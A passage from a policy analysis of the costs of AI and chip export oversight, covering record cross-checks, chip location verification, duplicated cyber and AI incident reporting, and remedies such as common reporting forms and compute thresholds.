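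| 60% | 480 | 19,200 | 19,200 |
| 10% | 80 | 3,200 | 3,200 |

The two rates are close to the first and latest rates for European derivatives. If an analyst works 1,600 hours a year, the regulator needs 12 analysts at the higher rate and two at the lower. Filing all 1,600 reports at 11 hours each takes 17,600 hours, so with bad data the companies spend more time explaining reports than writing them.

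Twelve analysts at an assumed $200,000 each would cost $2.4 million, about half a percent of the BIS request, so the regulator in this example could easily afford to compare the records. Finding analysts who understand both data centers and export law might be harder, and inspections abroad would add a lot to the cost.

Avellar and Grunewald therefore propose having language models review the documents so that compliance officers can concentrate on high-risk cases. The models would help catch missing forms and wrong addresses, but someone would still have to visit a suspicious warehouse.

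When choosing their ten methods, they considered direct spending, the burden on companies, and how hard each method would be for BIS to put into practice. They judged all three qualitatively, without a formal model. They also rated how much access each method needs to a company's buildings or private data.

| Method rated highly effective | Access required |
|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Invasive |
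| Random return request | Relatively invasive |
| Delay-based location check | Not invasive |

The location check looks like the best value by these ratings, and chip makers would do most of the work. If it covered a million exported chips, the servers would cost between $2.50 and $12.50 per chip each year.

Asking owners to return chips to embassies saves inspectors a journey, but the embassies would need secure storage, procedures for receiving the chips and staff who can recognize a fake. BIS might also keep spare chips to lend to owners while it examines theirs. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, to limit the cost.

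### Reporting the same cyberattack many times

American companies already have to file overlapping reports about cyberattacks. In 2023 the US Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements for reporting these incidents, in force at 22 agencies. The requirements differed in what counted as an incident, how soon a company had to report it and what the report had to contain. The department recommended common definitions and deadlines, a model form that agencies could adopt, and a study of whether to create a single website for all reports.

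Progress since then has been slow. In April 2024 the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) proposed a broad requirement to report serious incidents within 72 hours. A company could skip this report if it had already sent a substantially similar one to an agency that had an agreement to share it with CISA. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for completing the rule. Meanwhile, the Securities and Exchange Commission had begun requiring public companies to disclose a serious attack within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors.

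CISA estimated that its proposal would cost $2.6 billion over 11 years, with companies paying $1.4 billion and the federal government $1.2 billion. The proposal would cover about 316,000 companies and other organizations, so the private share averages roughly $400 each per year. The government's share would pay for receiving and using the reports, which suggests that estimates covering only companies can miss almost half the cost.

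In AI oversight, reports of safety incidents are the most similar to reports of cyberattacks. From January 2027, a developer may have to report the same incident to California, New York and the European Commission. Like reports of a cyberattack, these would all come from the same company, so combining them would not remove an independent source.

Reports on chips and computing are different because they come from a chip seller, a cloud provider and an AI developer. A single website could collect all three, but if one company filed a single report in their place, there would be nothing to compare it with.

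### Which remedies keep the independent records

The main ways to reduce duplication differ in how much evidence they remove along with the paperwork.

| Remedy | Work it removes | What a regulator could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies share one filing | Repeat filings by the same company | A chance to catch a company giving agencies different accounts |
| One government accepts another's report | A repeat filing | The report itself, unless the other government passes it on |
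| Agencies adopt a common form | Conversions between definitions, and many false mismatches | Anything the common definition leaves out |
| Governments raise the threshold | All reports from smaller companies or runs | Every record below the threshold |
| One company relies on another's check | Repeat investigations | An independent source |

Exporters already file a single US export declaration that three agencies use. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could also give approved auditors secure access to the relevant declarations, so that the auditors don't have to ask the exporter for another copy. This would also improve the audit, because the exporter couldn't prepare a different version for the auditor.

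In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports under several laws on cybersecurity, data protection and finance. A similar system for AI incidents would have to meet the shortest deadline. A developer could send a brief first notice within 24 hours if lives were at risk, and later add the details each government needs.

California's SB 53 already lets the state's Office of Emergency Services choose a federal law or guidance document on reporting safety incidents that developers may follow instead of the state's rules. Its standards must be at least as strict as the state's, but it doesn't have to require a report to California. The state would save its developers some work, but it would no longer receive their incident reports unless the federal agency shared them. The option probably has little practical use yet because there is no standing federal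 duty to report such incidents.

Common forms are the safest way to save a lot of work on chip and computing reports, because each company still reports from its own records. In the example of the 800 comparisons, a form that cut the mismatch rate from 60% to 10% would save the government 16,000 hours a year and the companies another 16,000. Companies would have to pay once to change their software, and the agencies would need to review the common definition regularly as training methods change.

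Higher thresholds help small companies most, but they don't reduce duplication for companies that still have to report. They can also exempt more computing power than they seem to. According to CSIS, the rescinded AI Diffusion Rule included an exception for small shipments of roughly 1,700 H100-equivalents. At 40% utilization, 1,700 H100s could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 172 days.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest tying the threshold for some checks to the amount of computing power the world produces each year, so that the checks don't gradually spread to ordinary customers. This would keep the number of reports manageable. But the threshold would rise as production grew, while the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling. A government that adopted this threshold to save paperwork would have to accept reports that covered fewer capable models each year,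 or keep a separate record of the chips below the threshold.
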